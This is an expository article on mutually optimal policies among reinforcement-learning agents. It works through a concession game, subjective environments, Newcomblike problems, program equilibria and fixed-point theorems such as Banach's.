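# Mutually optimal policies: circular definitions and the existence of fixed points

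## Agents that are part of one another's environment

Policies, or rules of behaviour, are mutually optimal when each agent's policy is the best one available to it while the others follow theirs. The idea is central to game theory, which economists and biologists apply to price wars, bargaining and fights between animals. It also matters in the theory of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that choose actions to collect reward. The definition is circular because each agent's best policy depends on the policies of the others, and their best policies depend on its own. A circular definition may have no solution or several, so the existence of a solution needs a proof. The proof usually relies on a fixed-point theorem, which gives conditions under which a map returns some input unchanged.

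### A single agent

The definitions are easier to follow with one agent, because there is no circularity. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives them for an agent and an environment that interact in rounds. In each round the agent takes an action and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. A robot's actions, for example, are its motor movements and the data packets it sends over a network. Its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and a human supervisor might supply the reward. The history is the list of all actions taken and percepts received so far. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action for every history. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept for every history and action. Both rules cover every possible history,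 including those that never occur.

A policy and an environment together determine the probability of each course of events, and so the agent's expected reward. The sum of rewards over unlimited time may be infinite, so the standard solution is to count a reward n rounds ahead γⁿ times as much as a reward now, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, all rewards 44 or more rounds away together carry less than one percent of the total weight. The value of a policy in an environment is the expected discounted sum of rewards. A policy is optimal if, after every history, no other policy has a higher value from there on.

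Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter proved that every environment has a deterministic optimal policy under mild conditions: rewards are bounded, there are finitely many actions and percepts, and the discount weights have a finite sum. There may be more than one optimal policy, because when two actions have exactly the same value, the agent can take either, or choose between them at random, and still be optimal. These ties matter much more when there are several agents than when there is only one.

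### The circle

When there are two agents, each one's perceptions and rewards depend on the other's actions as well as its own, so each agent is part of the other's environment. If both are to have optimal policies, agent 1's optimal policy depends on its environment, which contains agent 2's optimal policy. That policy depends on agent 2's environment, which contains agent 1's optimal policy, so the definition is circular.

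Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give this same circular definition for any number of agents. They concede that it "seems ill-defined" at first glance, but prove that it has a solution whenever a program with access to a certain randomizing oracle can compute the rules of the interaction.

Much of the apparent paradox comes from reading the definition as a procedure for finding the policies. If agent 1 tries to find its policy by simulating agent 2, and agent 2 does so by simulating agent 1, then agent 1 has to simulate agent 2 simulating agent 1, and neither computation ever ends. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) describe this regress in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, but they also point out that the definition is sound as a test of two given policies. If agent 2's policy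 is held fixed, agent 1 faces an ordinary environment in which its policy either is optimal or is not. The same is true of agent 2 when agent 1's policy is held fixed, so neither check is circular. Similarly, the equation x = 6 − x has the unknown on both sides, but 3 satisfies it. The definition does not guarantee, however, that a pair of policies that passes both checks exists.

### The concession game

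For example, suppose two agents play a game in rounds. In each round, both choose at the same moment whether to stay or concede. The game ends when at least one of them concedes. If only one concedes, the one who stayed gets 3 and the other gets 0. If both concede, both get 0. If both stay, each loses 1 and they play another round.

| | Agent 2 stays | Agent 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 stays** | each loses 1; play continues | agent 1 gets 3, agent 2 gets 0; end |
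| **Agent 1 concedes** | agent 1 gets 0, agent 2 gets 3; end | both get 0; end |

This is a version of the war of attrition. According to *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, John Maynard Smith introduced that game in 1974 to study animal conflicts, and economists later applied it to price wars and bargaining. In the continuous-time form, each player chooses when to give up if the other has not already done so. Morgan (2005), in *Supplemental Notes on Wars of Attrition*, instead uses separate rounds, with two firms fighting for a monopoly worth v at a cost of 1 per round. The concession game is his model with v = 3.

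The game fits the definitions above with two small adjustments. Those definitions let the rounds go on for ever, so the end of the game has to mean that every later reward is 0. Theorists also often require rewards between 0 and 1, and −1 and 3 are outside that range. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that multiplying all rewards by a positive constant and adding another constant doesn't change which policies are optimal. Adding 1 and dividing by 4 turns −1, 0 and 3 into 0, 1/4 and 1.

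While the game is still running, the only possible history is that both agents have stayed in every round so far. A policy therefore only has to give the probability of conceding in each round. The simplest policies use the same probability in every round.

Suppose agent 2 has such a policy and concedes with probability q in each round. Agent 1 then has a perfectly ordinary environment. Take γ = 0.9 and let V be the value, for agent 1, of always staying. With probability q agent 2 concedes at once and agent 1 gets 3. With probability 1 − q both stay, and agent 1 loses 1 and finds itself one round later in the same situation as before, which is worth 0.9V from today's point of view. So

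V = 3q + (1 − q)(−1 + 0.9V).

Moving the terms with V to one side gives V(1 − 0.9(1 − q)) = 3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1, and therefore

V = (4q − 1)/(1 − 0.9(1 − q)).

The denominator is never smaller than 0.1, so V has the same sign as 4q − 1. Conceding is worth 0 whatever agent 2 does, so always staying is better than conceding if q is above 1/4, worse if q is below 1/4, and equally good at 1/4. Always staying is worth about 1.8 against an agent that concedes half the time, about −3.2 against one that concedes a tenth of the time, and −10 against one that never concedes.

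Agent 1 could also stay for some rounds and then give up, but this is never better than the better of the two extremes, staying for ever and giving up at once. The first round of staying contributes 4q − 1 in expectation, and each further round contributes the same amount times a positive factor that accounts for discounting and for the chance that the game lasts that long. All the contributions therefore have the same sign, so staying for ever is optimal when q > 1/4 and giving up at once is optimal when q < 1/4. At q = 1/4 every contribution is zero, and every policy for agent 1 has value 0. Since agent 2's chance of conceding never changes, the same comparison holds after every history, as the definition of an optimal policy requires.

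The discount factor affects the size of V but not the threshold. Morgan finds the same for a general prize, where the critical probability is 1/(1 + v). Past losses don't affect his result either, because they are the same whether the agent now stays or concedes.

### Three solutions

A best response is a policy that is optimal given what the other agents do. By the calculation above, agent 1's best response to a constant q is never to concede if q is above 1/4 and to concede at once if q is below 1/4. If q equals 1/4, every policy is a best response. The game is symmetric, so agent 2's best responses to agent 1's concession probability p follow the same pattern.

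A solution is a pair (p, q) in which each number is a best response to the other. If q is above 1/4, agent 1 must never concede, so p = 0. Agent 2 must then concede at once, so q = 1, and the solution is (0, 1). If q is below 1/4, agent 1 must concede at once, agent 2 must then never concede, and the solution is (1, 0). If q is exactly 1/4, any p is a best response for agent 1, but q = 1/4 is a best response for agent 2 only if p is also 1/4. The third and last solution in constant probabilities is therefore (1/4, 1/4).

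In (0, 1), agent 1 collects 3 in the first round and agent 2 gets nothing. Agent 2 concedes because agent 1 never will, and agent 1 never concedes because agent 2 always does. Each policy is justified only by the other, and the reverse pair, (1, 0), is equally justified.

In the stranger solution, (1/4, 1/4), each round ends the game with probability 7/16, so the contest lasts a little over two rounds on average. Six times in seven one of the agents wins the prize, and otherwise both concede in the same round. The value for each agent is 0, because the expected loss from staying equals the expected prize. Every policy is equally good against an opponent that concedes with probability 1/4, so neither agent has a reason of its own to concede with that probability. The probability is 1/4 because that makes the *other* agent indifferent. If only agent 1's prize rises from 3 to 9, agent 1 therefore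 still concedes with probability 1/4, while agent 2's probability falls to 1/10. Oddly, the agent with more to gain is now more likely than its opponent to concede in any given round. If this seems implausible as a description of behaviour, that is some reason to doubt that agents would play the solution, but the solution is still mutually optimal.

The three pairs are also the fixed points of the map that takes each pair (p, q) to the set of all pairs made of a best response to q for agent 1 and a best response to p for agent 2. The map takes (1/2, 1/2) to the single pair (0, 0), since both agents should stay against an opponent that concedes half the time. It takes (0, 1) to (0, 1) alone, and (1/4, 1/4) to every pair. A fixed point of a set-valued map is an input that belongs to its own output set, so (0, 1) and (1/4, 1/4) are fixed points and (1/2, 1/2) is not. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person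 Games* (Nash, 1950) gives the general definition in nearly the same words. One list of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in it does as well as possible against the other players' strategies in the second list, and an equilibrium point is a list that counters itself. Game theorists now call this a Nash equilibrium, which is a profile (one policy for each agent) in which every agent plays a best response.

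### What has to be shown

For games in general, we need to establish whether a solution exists, whether it is unique, and whether the agents can reach it. In the concession game, checking a few cases was enough to prove existence, but only because each policy was a single number. A policy usually has a separate entry for each of infinitely many histories, which is too many to check by hand. Existence is also not guaranteed. Suppose both agents must run the same constant policy and may not randomize. If both stay, each would rather concede, and if both concede, each would rather stay, so there is no solution. Nash's proof for players who may randomize over finitely many strategies, and the later proofs for policies over unlimited time, have to rule out such failures.

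This small example has three solutions, worth (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3) to the two agents. Nash observed that different equilibria of a game can give the players different expected payoffs, though not in two-person games where one side's gain is the other's loss. With more than one solution, each agent can choose a policy that belongs to some solution without the pair being a solution. If agent 1 plays its part in (0, 1) while agent 2 plays its part in (1, 0), both stay for ever and each ends up with −10. The agents can also fail to reach a solution when they start at (1/2, 1/2) and each keeps switching to its best response to the other's last policy. If they switch at the same time, they go to (0, 0), then to (1, 1), then back to (0, 0), and never settle. If they take turns, they settle after one switch each, on the solution that favours whichever agent moved first.

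## Turning the other agents' policies into one agent's environment

In the concession game, agent 1 faces an ordinary environment once agent 2 has a fixed policy. This is easy to see because both agents can observe everything that happens. In most games, agents can't observe everything. For example, a card player doesn't see the other hands, so the other players act on information he lacks. A short proof shows that the game and the other players together still form an environment in the sense defined above. Leike and colleagues call this the agent's subjective environment.

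### Building the subjective environment

A multi-agent environment is a rule that takes one action from each agent in every round and returns one percept to each. The probabilities of the percepts may depend on every agent's earlier actions and percepts, but each agent sees only its own, so its policy can depend only on those.

With two agents, let h₁ be agent 1's history and h₂ agent 2's. The joint probability of the two histories is a product with a few factors for each round. The agents choose at the same moment, so the chance of a particular pair of actions is the probability that agent 1's policy gives to the first times the probability that agent 2's policy gives to the second. The remaining factor is the probability that the multi-agent environment gives to the two percepts. Collecting the factors of each kind over all rounds gives

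P(h₁, h₂) = A₁(h₁) × A₂(h₂) × S(h₁, h₂),

where A₁(h₁) is the product of the probabilities that agent 1's policy gave to its actions, A₂(h₂) is the same for agent 2, and S(h₁, h₂) is the product of the percept probabilities.

Agent 1 doesn't see h₂, so the probability of its own history is the sum of this product over every h₂ that agent 2 might have had. The factor A₁(h₁) depends only on what agent 1 sees. It is therefore the same in every term and can stand in front of the sum:

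P(h₁) = A₁(h₁) × W(h₁), where W(h₁) is the sum of A₂(h₂) × S(h₁, h₂) over all h₂.

W(h₁) is the probability that agent 1 would receive the percepts in h₁ if it took the actions in h₁ come what may.

Now suppose that agent 1 has history h and takes action a. The probability that its next percept is e is the probability of h, a and e together, divided by the probability of h and a. If π₁(a | h) is the probability that agent 1's policy gives to a after h, then

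P(e | h, a) = [A₁(h) × π₁(a | h) × W(h, a, e)] / [A₁(h) × π₁(a | h) × W(h)] = W(h, a, e) / W(h).

The denominator contains W(h) because the probabilities of agent 2's possible actions in the current round sum to 1. Agent 1's policy contributes the same factors to the numerator and the denominator, so they cancel. Wyeth and colleagues carry out this cancellation for any number of agents, with A₂ replaced by a product over all the other agents.

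Because of this cancellation, agent 1's environment stays the same whichever policy it chooses. "The best policy in its environment" therefore has a fixed meaning, and everything known about single agents applies. For example, by Lattimore and Hutter's result, agent 1 has a deterministic best response to fixed policies of the others, even if those policies are random. The cancellation also resolves an apparent circularity for agents that only have beliefs about one another. Wyeth and colleagues describe each player's beliefs by a list of policies, one for every player including itself, and require the player's own policy to be optimal given that list. This requirement isn't circular, because the player's own entry in the list doesn't affect the environment it believes it is in.

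### An opponent with a secret

Suppose agent 2 privately sees a fair coin toss before the concession game begins. (Formally, the coin is a percept that agent 2 alone receives in a preliminary round, in which actions have no effect.) If the coin lands heads, agent 2 concedes with probability 1/2 in each round, and if it lands tails, agent 2 never concedes.

For agent 1, the chance that agent 2 concedes in the first round is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If agent 2 stays, the chance of heads falls to 1/3, because agent 2 always stays after tails but only half the time after heads. The chance that agent 2 concedes in the next round then falls to 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.

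The formula gives the same numbers. The chance that agent 2 stays for n rounds is 1/2 × (1/2)ⁿ + 1/2, with one term for each side of the coin. This is W for the history in which both agents have stayed n times.

| Rounds in which both have stayed | W | Chance of heads | Chance that agent 2 concedes next | Agent 1's expected reward from one more round of staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
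| 1 | 3/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 | −1/3 |
| 2 | 5/8 | 1/5 | 1/10 | −3/5 |
| 3 | 9/16 | 1/9 | 1/18 | −7/9 |

Agent 1's policy does not affect these chances. If agent 1 stays with probability s in each round, the probability that both agents stay twice and agent 1 then stays while agent 2 concedes is s³ × 1/16. The probability that both stay twice and agent 1 stays again, whatever agent 2 does, is s³ × 5/8. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the chance that agent 2 concedes after both have stayed twice, which is 1/10 for every s above 0.

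The rules of the game don't change between rounds, and neither does agent 2's behaviour once the coin has landed. But agent 1's environment changes from round to round, because each round of staying is evidence about the coin. In a richer game, the evidence could be anywhere in the history, so the definition of an environment lets the probabilities depend on the whole history.

This also affects what agent 1 should do. Against an opponent that concedes with a constant probability of 1/4, every policy is worth 0. The opponent with the coin also concedes with probability 1/4 in the first round, but against it agent 1 should stay for at most one round. Staying forever is worth about 1.8 after heads and −10 after tails, which averages to about −4.1.

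### Histories that the other agents rule out

The formula's denominator can be zero for two reasons, one of which is harmless. If agent 1 always concedes, s is 0 in the example above and the original fraction is 0/0. After the cancellation, however, W(h, a, e)/W(h) still has a value, so agent 1 can work out what would happen if it stayed. It needs to know this to determine whether conceding is optimal.

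The other case, in which the other agents' policies give a history h probability zero, is more serious because W(h) itself is zero and the zero does not cancel. In the solution of the concession game where agent 1 concedes in every round and agent 2 never does, agent 2's subjective environment gives probability zero to agent 1 staying in the first round. If agent 1 stays anyway, the formula for what agent 2 should expect in the second round gives 0/0, so any expectation is consistent with it.

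The answer doesn't affect agent 2's value at the start of the game, which is 3 either way, because the history never occurs under these policies. But it can affect whether agent 1's policy is optimal, because agent 2's policy is part of agent 1's environment and agent 1 can bring the history about by staying. Suppose agent 2 takes the first-round surprise to mean that agent 1 will now stay for ever. Its best action is then to concede in the second round. If agent 1 knows this, it can stay for two rounds and earn −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7, which is better than the 0 it gets by conceding at once. Agent 1's policy is then no longer optimal, and the solution fails. If agent 2 instead expects agent 1 to concede in the second round, it keeps staying, and the solution holds.

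Whether two policies are mutually optimal can therefore depend on the percept probabilities we choose after histories of probability zero. Wyeth and colleagues define an environment's percept probabilities only after histories of nonzero probability. The definition of an optimal policy covers every history, though, and it has no clear meaning where the environment has no probabilities. The same difficulty arises when Wyeth and colleagues, and also Leike and colleagues, claim that the policies they construct are subgame perfect, meaning that the policies remain best responses after every history. There are three common ways to supply the missing probabilities.

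Under perfect monitoring, every agent sees all past actions of all agents. If there are also no private percepts, agent 1 can reconstruct agent 2's history from its own. The sum in W then has a single term, and the factors from earlier rounds cancel. This leaves the probability that agent 2's policy gives to its next action, times the probability of the percept that follows. Since a policy gives action probabilities even after histories that never occur, we can define the environment as this product, which is never 0/0. In the concession game without the coin, agent 1's policy is to concede in both the first and second rounds. Agent 2 should therefore expect agent 1 to concede, and the solution still holds.

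This repair makes the strong assumption that an agent which has just departed from its policy will follow it from now on. If agent 1 has stayed ten times in a row, agent 2 must still be certain that agent 1 will concede in the eleventh round, even though it would be more natural to conclude that agent 1 isn't following the supposed policy at all.

The repair also fails when some information is private. Suppose only agent 2 sees the coin, and its policy is to concede in the first round however the coin lands. If it somehow stays instead, its policy is to concede in every later round after heads and in none after tails. When agent 1 sees agent 2 stay, it can't predict agent 2's later moves without knowing how the coin landed, and the formula no longer gives a probability for the coin.

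**Small mistakes.** We could instead suppose that in each round every agent has a small probability ε of choosing its action at random. Every action then has a positive probability, so the other agents' policies no longer rule out any history the game allows. We can calculate the environment for each ε and then let ε go to zero. In the concession game, agent 2 would attribute the unexpected stay to a mistake and expect agent 1 to concede in the next round with a probability close to 1, which agrees with the first repair.

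The result depends on what kind of mistakes we allow, though. Suppose agent 1 makes no separate mistakes in each round, but has a small probability of being stuck, meaning it stays for the whole game. Once agent 1 has stayed, agent 2 can be certain that it is stuck, however small the probability was at the start. Agent 2 should then concede, which is the reaction that made the solution collapse. In the version with the coin, the relative probabilities of the mistakes matter too. If agent 2 stays by mistake with probability ε after heads and ε² after tails, agent 1 becomes almost certain of heads as ε shrinks. If the two probabilities are equal, the chance of heads remains 1/2.

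**Explicit beliefs.** The third option is to make beliefs part of the solution. Each agent has a policy and a probability for every hidden fact at every history, including histories that should never occur, and the policy has to be optimal given these probabilities. In the last example, let b be the probability that agent 1 gives to heads after the unexpected stay. If it stays for one more round and then gives up, it expects 3b − (1 − b) = 4b − 1, so it should stay if b is above 1/4 and concede if b is below. The best-known version of this idea is sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982. It requires the beliefs to be limits of beliefs that small mistakes would produce, which excludes some arbitrary choices but often leaves several.

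### True and believed environments

An agent's subjective environment is subjective only in that it is described from that agent's point of view. The game and the other agents' actual policies determine it completely, apart from the gap just mentioned. It does not depend on the agent's opinions, and the agent may know nothing about it.

In *Subjective Games and Equilibria* (1993), Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer use the word in its more usual sense. They point out that the standard equilibrium concepts require players to know the game and their opponents' strategies, which players often don't. They instead assign each player its own assessment, an "environment response function" that gives the probabilities of what the player will observe after each of its possible actions. This is the same kind of object as the subjective environment above, except that a player's assessment may be wrong. The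 player doesn't have to work out who the opponents are or what they are thinking, because only these probabilities affect its choice.

Some of these errors can last for ever. Kalai and Lehrer's *Subjective Equilibrium in Repeated Games* defines a subjective equilibrium as one in which each player plays a best response to its own beliefs and expects play to have the probabilities it actually has. Observation then never gives any player a reason to change its beliefs. Suppose agent 1 believes that agent 2 will never concede, and so concedes at once. Agent 2 would in fact have conceded in the second round, but agent 1 never reaches that round, so it never learns of its mistake. The two policies aren't mutually optimal, but they produce the same play as the solution in which agent 2 really never concedes. Kalai and Lehrer prove more generally that, in infinitely repeated games with perfect monitoring,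 behaviour in a subjective equilibrium approximates the behaviour in some Nash equilibrium.

An agent can also be mistaken about its own influence. Arslan and Yüksel (2020), in *Subjective Equilibria under Beliefs of Exogenous Uncertainty in Stochastic Dynamic Games*, study players who affect one another only through shared "environment variables", such as a market price, that depend on all the players' decisions. A player who treats such a variable as exogenous overlooks its own effect on it. In the true subjective environment, by contrast, the probabilities of later percepts reflect how the others react to the agent's actions.

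### When others react to the policy itself

The cancellation removes the factors that agent 1's policy contributes through its own actions. It assumes that the other factors, A₂ and S, stay the same when agent 1 changes its policy. This holds if agent 2 reacts only to agent 1's actions, even in elaborate ways, such as threatening to punish one action for the rest of the game. It fails if agent 2 reads agent 1's program, or otherwise predicts its policy, and acts on what it learns. A₂ then depends on agent 1's whole policy, including the probabilities of actions it never takes.

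Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study this situation in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the probabilities of the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the agent's action. In a Newcomblike decision process, these probabilities also depend directly on the agent's policy. One of their examples is a self-driving car. If the car chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style, other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way. The careful style may then do better. But if a whole fleet of cars is careful and everyone knows it, other drivers may cut them off, and the careful style loses some of its advantage.

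The name comes from Newcomb's problem. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent one that contains a smaller prize. A predictor has filled the opaque box only if it expects the agent to leave the other. In the version by Bell and colleagues, the opaque box contains 10 with probability p, where p is the probability with which the agent's policy takes that box alone, and the transparent box always contains 5. Taking one box earns 10p on average and taking both earns 10p + 5. For any given policy, then, taking both boxes is better by 5. But the value of the policy is

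p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p,

which is highest at p = 1. The best policy always takes one box and earns 10, while the policy of always taking both earns 5.

"Optimal" could now mean two things. The best policy is the one with the highest value when the environment adjusts to it. A policy is ratifiable, or strongly ratifiable in Bell and colleagues' terms, if it only takes actions that are best when we hold the environment's response to that policy fixed. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. In an ordinary environment the response never changes, so the two notions coincide.

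An agent that plays against a copy of itself faces the same split. In a symmetric game, Bell and colleagues note, a policy is ratifiable against a copy exactly when the two copies form a Nash equilibrium. In the concession game, the only such constant policy is to concede with probability 1/4, and it is worth 0. But if both copies concede with probability p, the value to each is

V = (1 − p)(4p − 1)/(1 − 0.9(1 − p)²),

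which reaches about 0.66 when p is about 0.56. That policy isn't ratifiable, because against an opponent that concedes more than a quarter of the time it is better to stay. The agent only does well with it because its copy doesn't stay either.

Philosophers disagree about whether a rational decision has to be ratifiable, but many learning algorithms can converge only to ratifiable policies. Bell and colleagues prove this for agents that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate, provided that the estimates become accurate whenever the policy converges. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent can converge only to taking both boxes, even though it then earns half as much as it could. Bell and colleagues also construct a problem with exactly one ratifiable policy where a common type of learner never converges, because it keeps moving away from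 that policy.

Sometimes the best policy is also ratifiable. In Death in Damascus, the agent chooses between Damascus and Aleppo. Death predicts the agent's policy and goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. The agent gets 10 if it avoids Death and 0 otherwise. If it chooses Damascus with probability p, then Damascus is worth 10(1 − p) and Aleppo is worth 10p. Only p = 1/2 is ratifiable, because at any other p the agent would do better by going to the city it visits less often. The value of the policy, 20p(1 − p), is also highest at p = 1/2. So the agent must randomize to do as well as possible, which is never necessary in a Markov decision process.

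Bell and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem for set-valued maps to prove that a ratifiable policy exists whenever the probabilities and rewards change continuously with the policy. They think this continuity assumption is realistic in many cases. Even someone with the agent's source code may be unable to extract its exact action probabilities and have to estimate them by running the program many times. These estimates then vary continuously with the policy.

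Without continuity there may be no ratifiable policy. Suppose Death always goes to Damascus if p is at least 1/2 and always goes to Aleppo otherwise. If p is at least 1/2, the agent should always choose Aleppo, so p would be 0. If p is below 1/2, the agent should always choose Damascus, so p would be 1. Therefore no value of p is ratifiable. The agent still has a best policy, p = 1/2, which earns 5 on average because the agent is in Aleppo half the time while Death waits in Damascus.

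## When a circular condition has a solution

The concession game has three solutions, while Death in Damascus has none when Death's choice of city jumps at p = 1/2. Both problems are circular, so circularity alone doesn't determine whether a solution exists.

### Constructions and conditions

Some definitions that refer to themselves are harmless. For example, the factorial of n is n times the factorial of n − 1, and the factorial of 0 is 1. The factorial of 3 therefore depends on that of 2, which depends on that of 1, which depends on that of 0. We already know the factorial of 0, so we can calculate the rest. Such a definition is constructive because it builds each value from earlier ones, and exactly one function fits it.

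The definition of mutually optimal policies is implicit, meaning that we can use it to test candidate policies but not to construct them. An implicit definition may have no solution, one solution or many. If x can only be 0 or 1, the condition x = 1 − x has no solution, because 1 − x is 1 when x is 0, and 0 when x is 1. If x can be any number from 0 to 1, the same condition has one solution, x = 1/2. Every number satisfies the condition x = x.

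Whether a solution exists therefore depends on the set of candidates as well as the condition. In the concession game, for example, two agents that must run the same constant policy have a solution only if they may randomize.

A circular condition can have solutions even if a program that follows it as a procedure never finishes, as with the two agents that simulate each other. For example, every constant function f satisfies f(n) = f(n + 1) for every whole number n. But a program that computes f(0) by first computing f(1), f(1) by first computing f(2), and so on, never finishes.

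An implicit definition is well defined only if a solution exists and is either unique or selected by a rule. For example, two numbers have the square 4, and by convention "the square root of 4" means the positive one. Sometimes we need neither uniqueness nor a rule, because what we want to know is the same for every solution. A single agent may have many optimal policies, but they all have the same value, so we can speak of the optimal value. We can't do this in the concession game, because its solutions don't all have the same value.

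### A last round

Suppose the agents in the concession game take turns instead of moving simultaneously. Agent 1 moves first, then agent 2, then agent 1 again, and the game ends after the third turn even if neither agent has conceded. On each turn, the agent moving can concede, which ends the game and gives the other agent a reward of 3, or stay, which gives both agents a reward of −1. The discount factor is still 0.9.

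We can solve this game by starting at the end. On the third turn, agent 1 gets 0 if it concedes and −1 if it stays, so it concedes. On the second turn, staying is worth −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7 to agent 2, so it stays. On the first turn, staying is worth −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9 to agent 1, because it loses 1 immediately and another 1 when agent 2 stays, so agent 1 concedes at once.

This method, called backward induction, is constructive in the same way as the factorial, since each choice depends only on later choices, which we have already worked out. Game theorists usually trace it to Ernst Zermelo's 1913 paper on chess. In 1953 Harold Kuhn proved that every finite game in which the players move one at a time and see all earlier moves has an equilibrium without randomization. The equilibrium that backward induction finds is also subgame perfect, because the method picks a best action at every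 point in the game, including points that play never reaches. If no player is ever indifferent between two actions, it is the only subgame perfect equilibrium.

If we add a fourth turn, for agent 2, then agent 1 stays instead and agent 2 concedes on its first turn. However many turns there are, the agent with the last one concedes at its first opportunity. So the winner changes with every turn we add, and the outcome doesn't approach a limit as the game gets longer. If the game has no last turn, backward induction has nowhere to start, and both outcomes are solutions.

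The method also works only if the agents move one at a time. Suppose they move simultaneously, as in the original game, but for at most ten rounds. The last round has the usual three solutions: agent 1 wins, agent 2 wins, or both concede with probability 1/4. Backward induction can't continue until we choose one of them. If we choose the solution in which agent 1 wins, then in the ninth round agent 1 should stay whatever agent 2 does, so agent 2 should concede. If we choose the solution in which both randomize, the tenth round is worth 0 to both agents, and the ninth round again has three solutions. Each additional round adds two solutions, so the ten-round game has 21.

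In such games, backward induction replaces one large circular condition with a smaller one for each round, but it can't show that the smaller conditions have solutions.

### Programs that stop by chance

A recursion with no predetermined last round can still end if it has some chance of stopping at every step. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) uses this idea for games in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium, a concept due to Moshe Tennenholtz, is a Nash equilibrium in which the players choose programs instead of actions. A program's reaction to the other program is then one of the rules of the game.

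The main example is the prisoner's dilemma. Each player either defects, taking 1 for itself, or cooperates, giving 3 to the other player. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A natural program for this game simulates the other program's play against it and copies the result. In *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld explains that if both players submit this program, each copy simulates the other forever. The condition that each program does what the other does is a version of x = x, and it has more than one solution, since it holds if both cooperate and also if both defect.

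Oesterheld's program instead cooperates with a small probability ε without running the other program. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its action, as before. When the program plays against itself, each level of simulation has probability ε of being the last, so the process ends with probability one. The innermost program cooperates, the program simulating it copies that action, and so on outwards until both players cooperate.

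The effect of ε is easy to see in an equation. If p is the probability that the program cooperates with its copy, then

p = ε + (1 − ε)p.

For any ε above 0, the only solution is p = 1. At ε = 0, the equation becomes p = p, and every probability solves it. If the program instead defected with probability ε, the equation would be p = (1 − ε)p, and the only solution would be p = 0. So even a tiny positive ε leaves one solution, and the action the program takes without looking determines which one.

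With ε = 0.05, each level leads to another with probability 0.95, so the expected number of levels E satisfies E = 1 + 0.95E, which gives E = 20. This is a case of the formula 1/(1 − δ), which Strass (2026) gives in *Repeated Play* for the expected length of a game that continues with probability δ after each stage. Filan gives the average as (1 − ε)/ε, or 19, which counts the simulations but not the program that starts them. Runs have no maximum depth, and about 0.6 percent go deeper than 100 levels.

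Stopping with probability one is also weaker than always stopping. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), a program gets its randomness from an infinite random string of bits. On some strings, two copies of the program would simulate each other forever, but those strings together have probability zero.

Two copies of Oesterheld's program are mutually optimal. If one player submits it and the other submits a program that cooperates with probability c, the second player expects 1 − c from its own defections and 3 × (0.05 + 0.95c) from the cooperation of Oesterheld's program. The total, 1.15 + 1.85c, reaches its maximum of 3 at c = 1. A second copy of Oesterheld's program achieves this maximum because the two copies cooperate with probability 1.

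Earlier work on program games used a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Two copies of this program also form an equilibrium and need no simulation, but a single extra space in one player's code makes both programs defect. Oesterheld's program doesn't have this weakness, since it reacts only to what the other program does.

The method runs into trouble with more than two players. Suppose each of three programs stops with probability ε and otherwise simulates both of the others. As Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out, each simulation then starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. With ε = 0.05 this is 1.9, so simulations start faster than they finish. A program halts if it stops at once or if both of its simulations halt, so the probability h of halting satisfies

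h = 0.05 + 0.95h².

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 1/19. The smaller one is correct, because the probability of halting within n levels starts at 0 and rises with n but never passes 1/19. So about 95 percent of runs never end. The probability of halting reaches 1 only if ε is at least 1/2, which means the programs ignore each other at least half the time.

Cooper and colleagues solve this problem by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to determine how many levels of simulation to run, and passes a shortened sequence to the programs it simulates, so all branches have a common depth limit. This lets simulation support any payoffs that the players can jointly achieve, as long as each player gets strictly more than the others could hold it to. Cooper and colleagues also prove that simulation without shared randomness can't support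 all the equilibria that Tennenholtz found for programs that compare source code.

### Maps that shrink distances

In 1922 Stefan Banach proved a theorem that doesn't require a recursion to end. It applies to contractions. A map from a set to itself is a contraction if it reduces the distance between any two points to at most a fixed fraction, less than 1, of what it was. For example, it might at least halve every distance. A contraction has exactly one fixed point, and applying the map repeatedly from any starting point brings us ever closer to it, provided the set has no gaps. This means that whenever the points of a sequence get arbitrarily close to one another, the sequence has a limit in the set.

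The proof is to apply the map repeatedly from any starting point. If the map at least halves distances, each step is at most half as long as the one before, so all the steps together are at most twice as long as the first. The sequence therefore converges to a limit, which the map must leave unchanged, so the limit is a fixed point. There can't be a second fixed point, because the map would have to bring the two closer together without moving either.

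The equation for the value of always staying in the concession game, V = 3q + (1 − q)(−1 + 0.9V), is a simple example. If two guesses for V differ by 1, the right-hand sides differ by 0.9(1 − q), which is less than 1. We can therefore find V by starting with any guess and repeatedly substituting the result back in.

Contractions can also arise from best responses. In Antoine Augustin Cournot's 1838 model of competition, firms decide how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose there are two firms and each earns 12 minus total output on every unit it sells, after costs. If the other firm produces q, a firm that produces x earns x(12 − x − q). This is highest at

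x = (12 − q)/2.

When the other firm's output changes by 1, the best response changes by only 1/2, so the map is a contraction. If both firms start at 0 and keep switching to their best responses, each produces 6, then 3, 4.5, 3.75 and 4.125. The distance from the equilibrium, 4, halves at every step.

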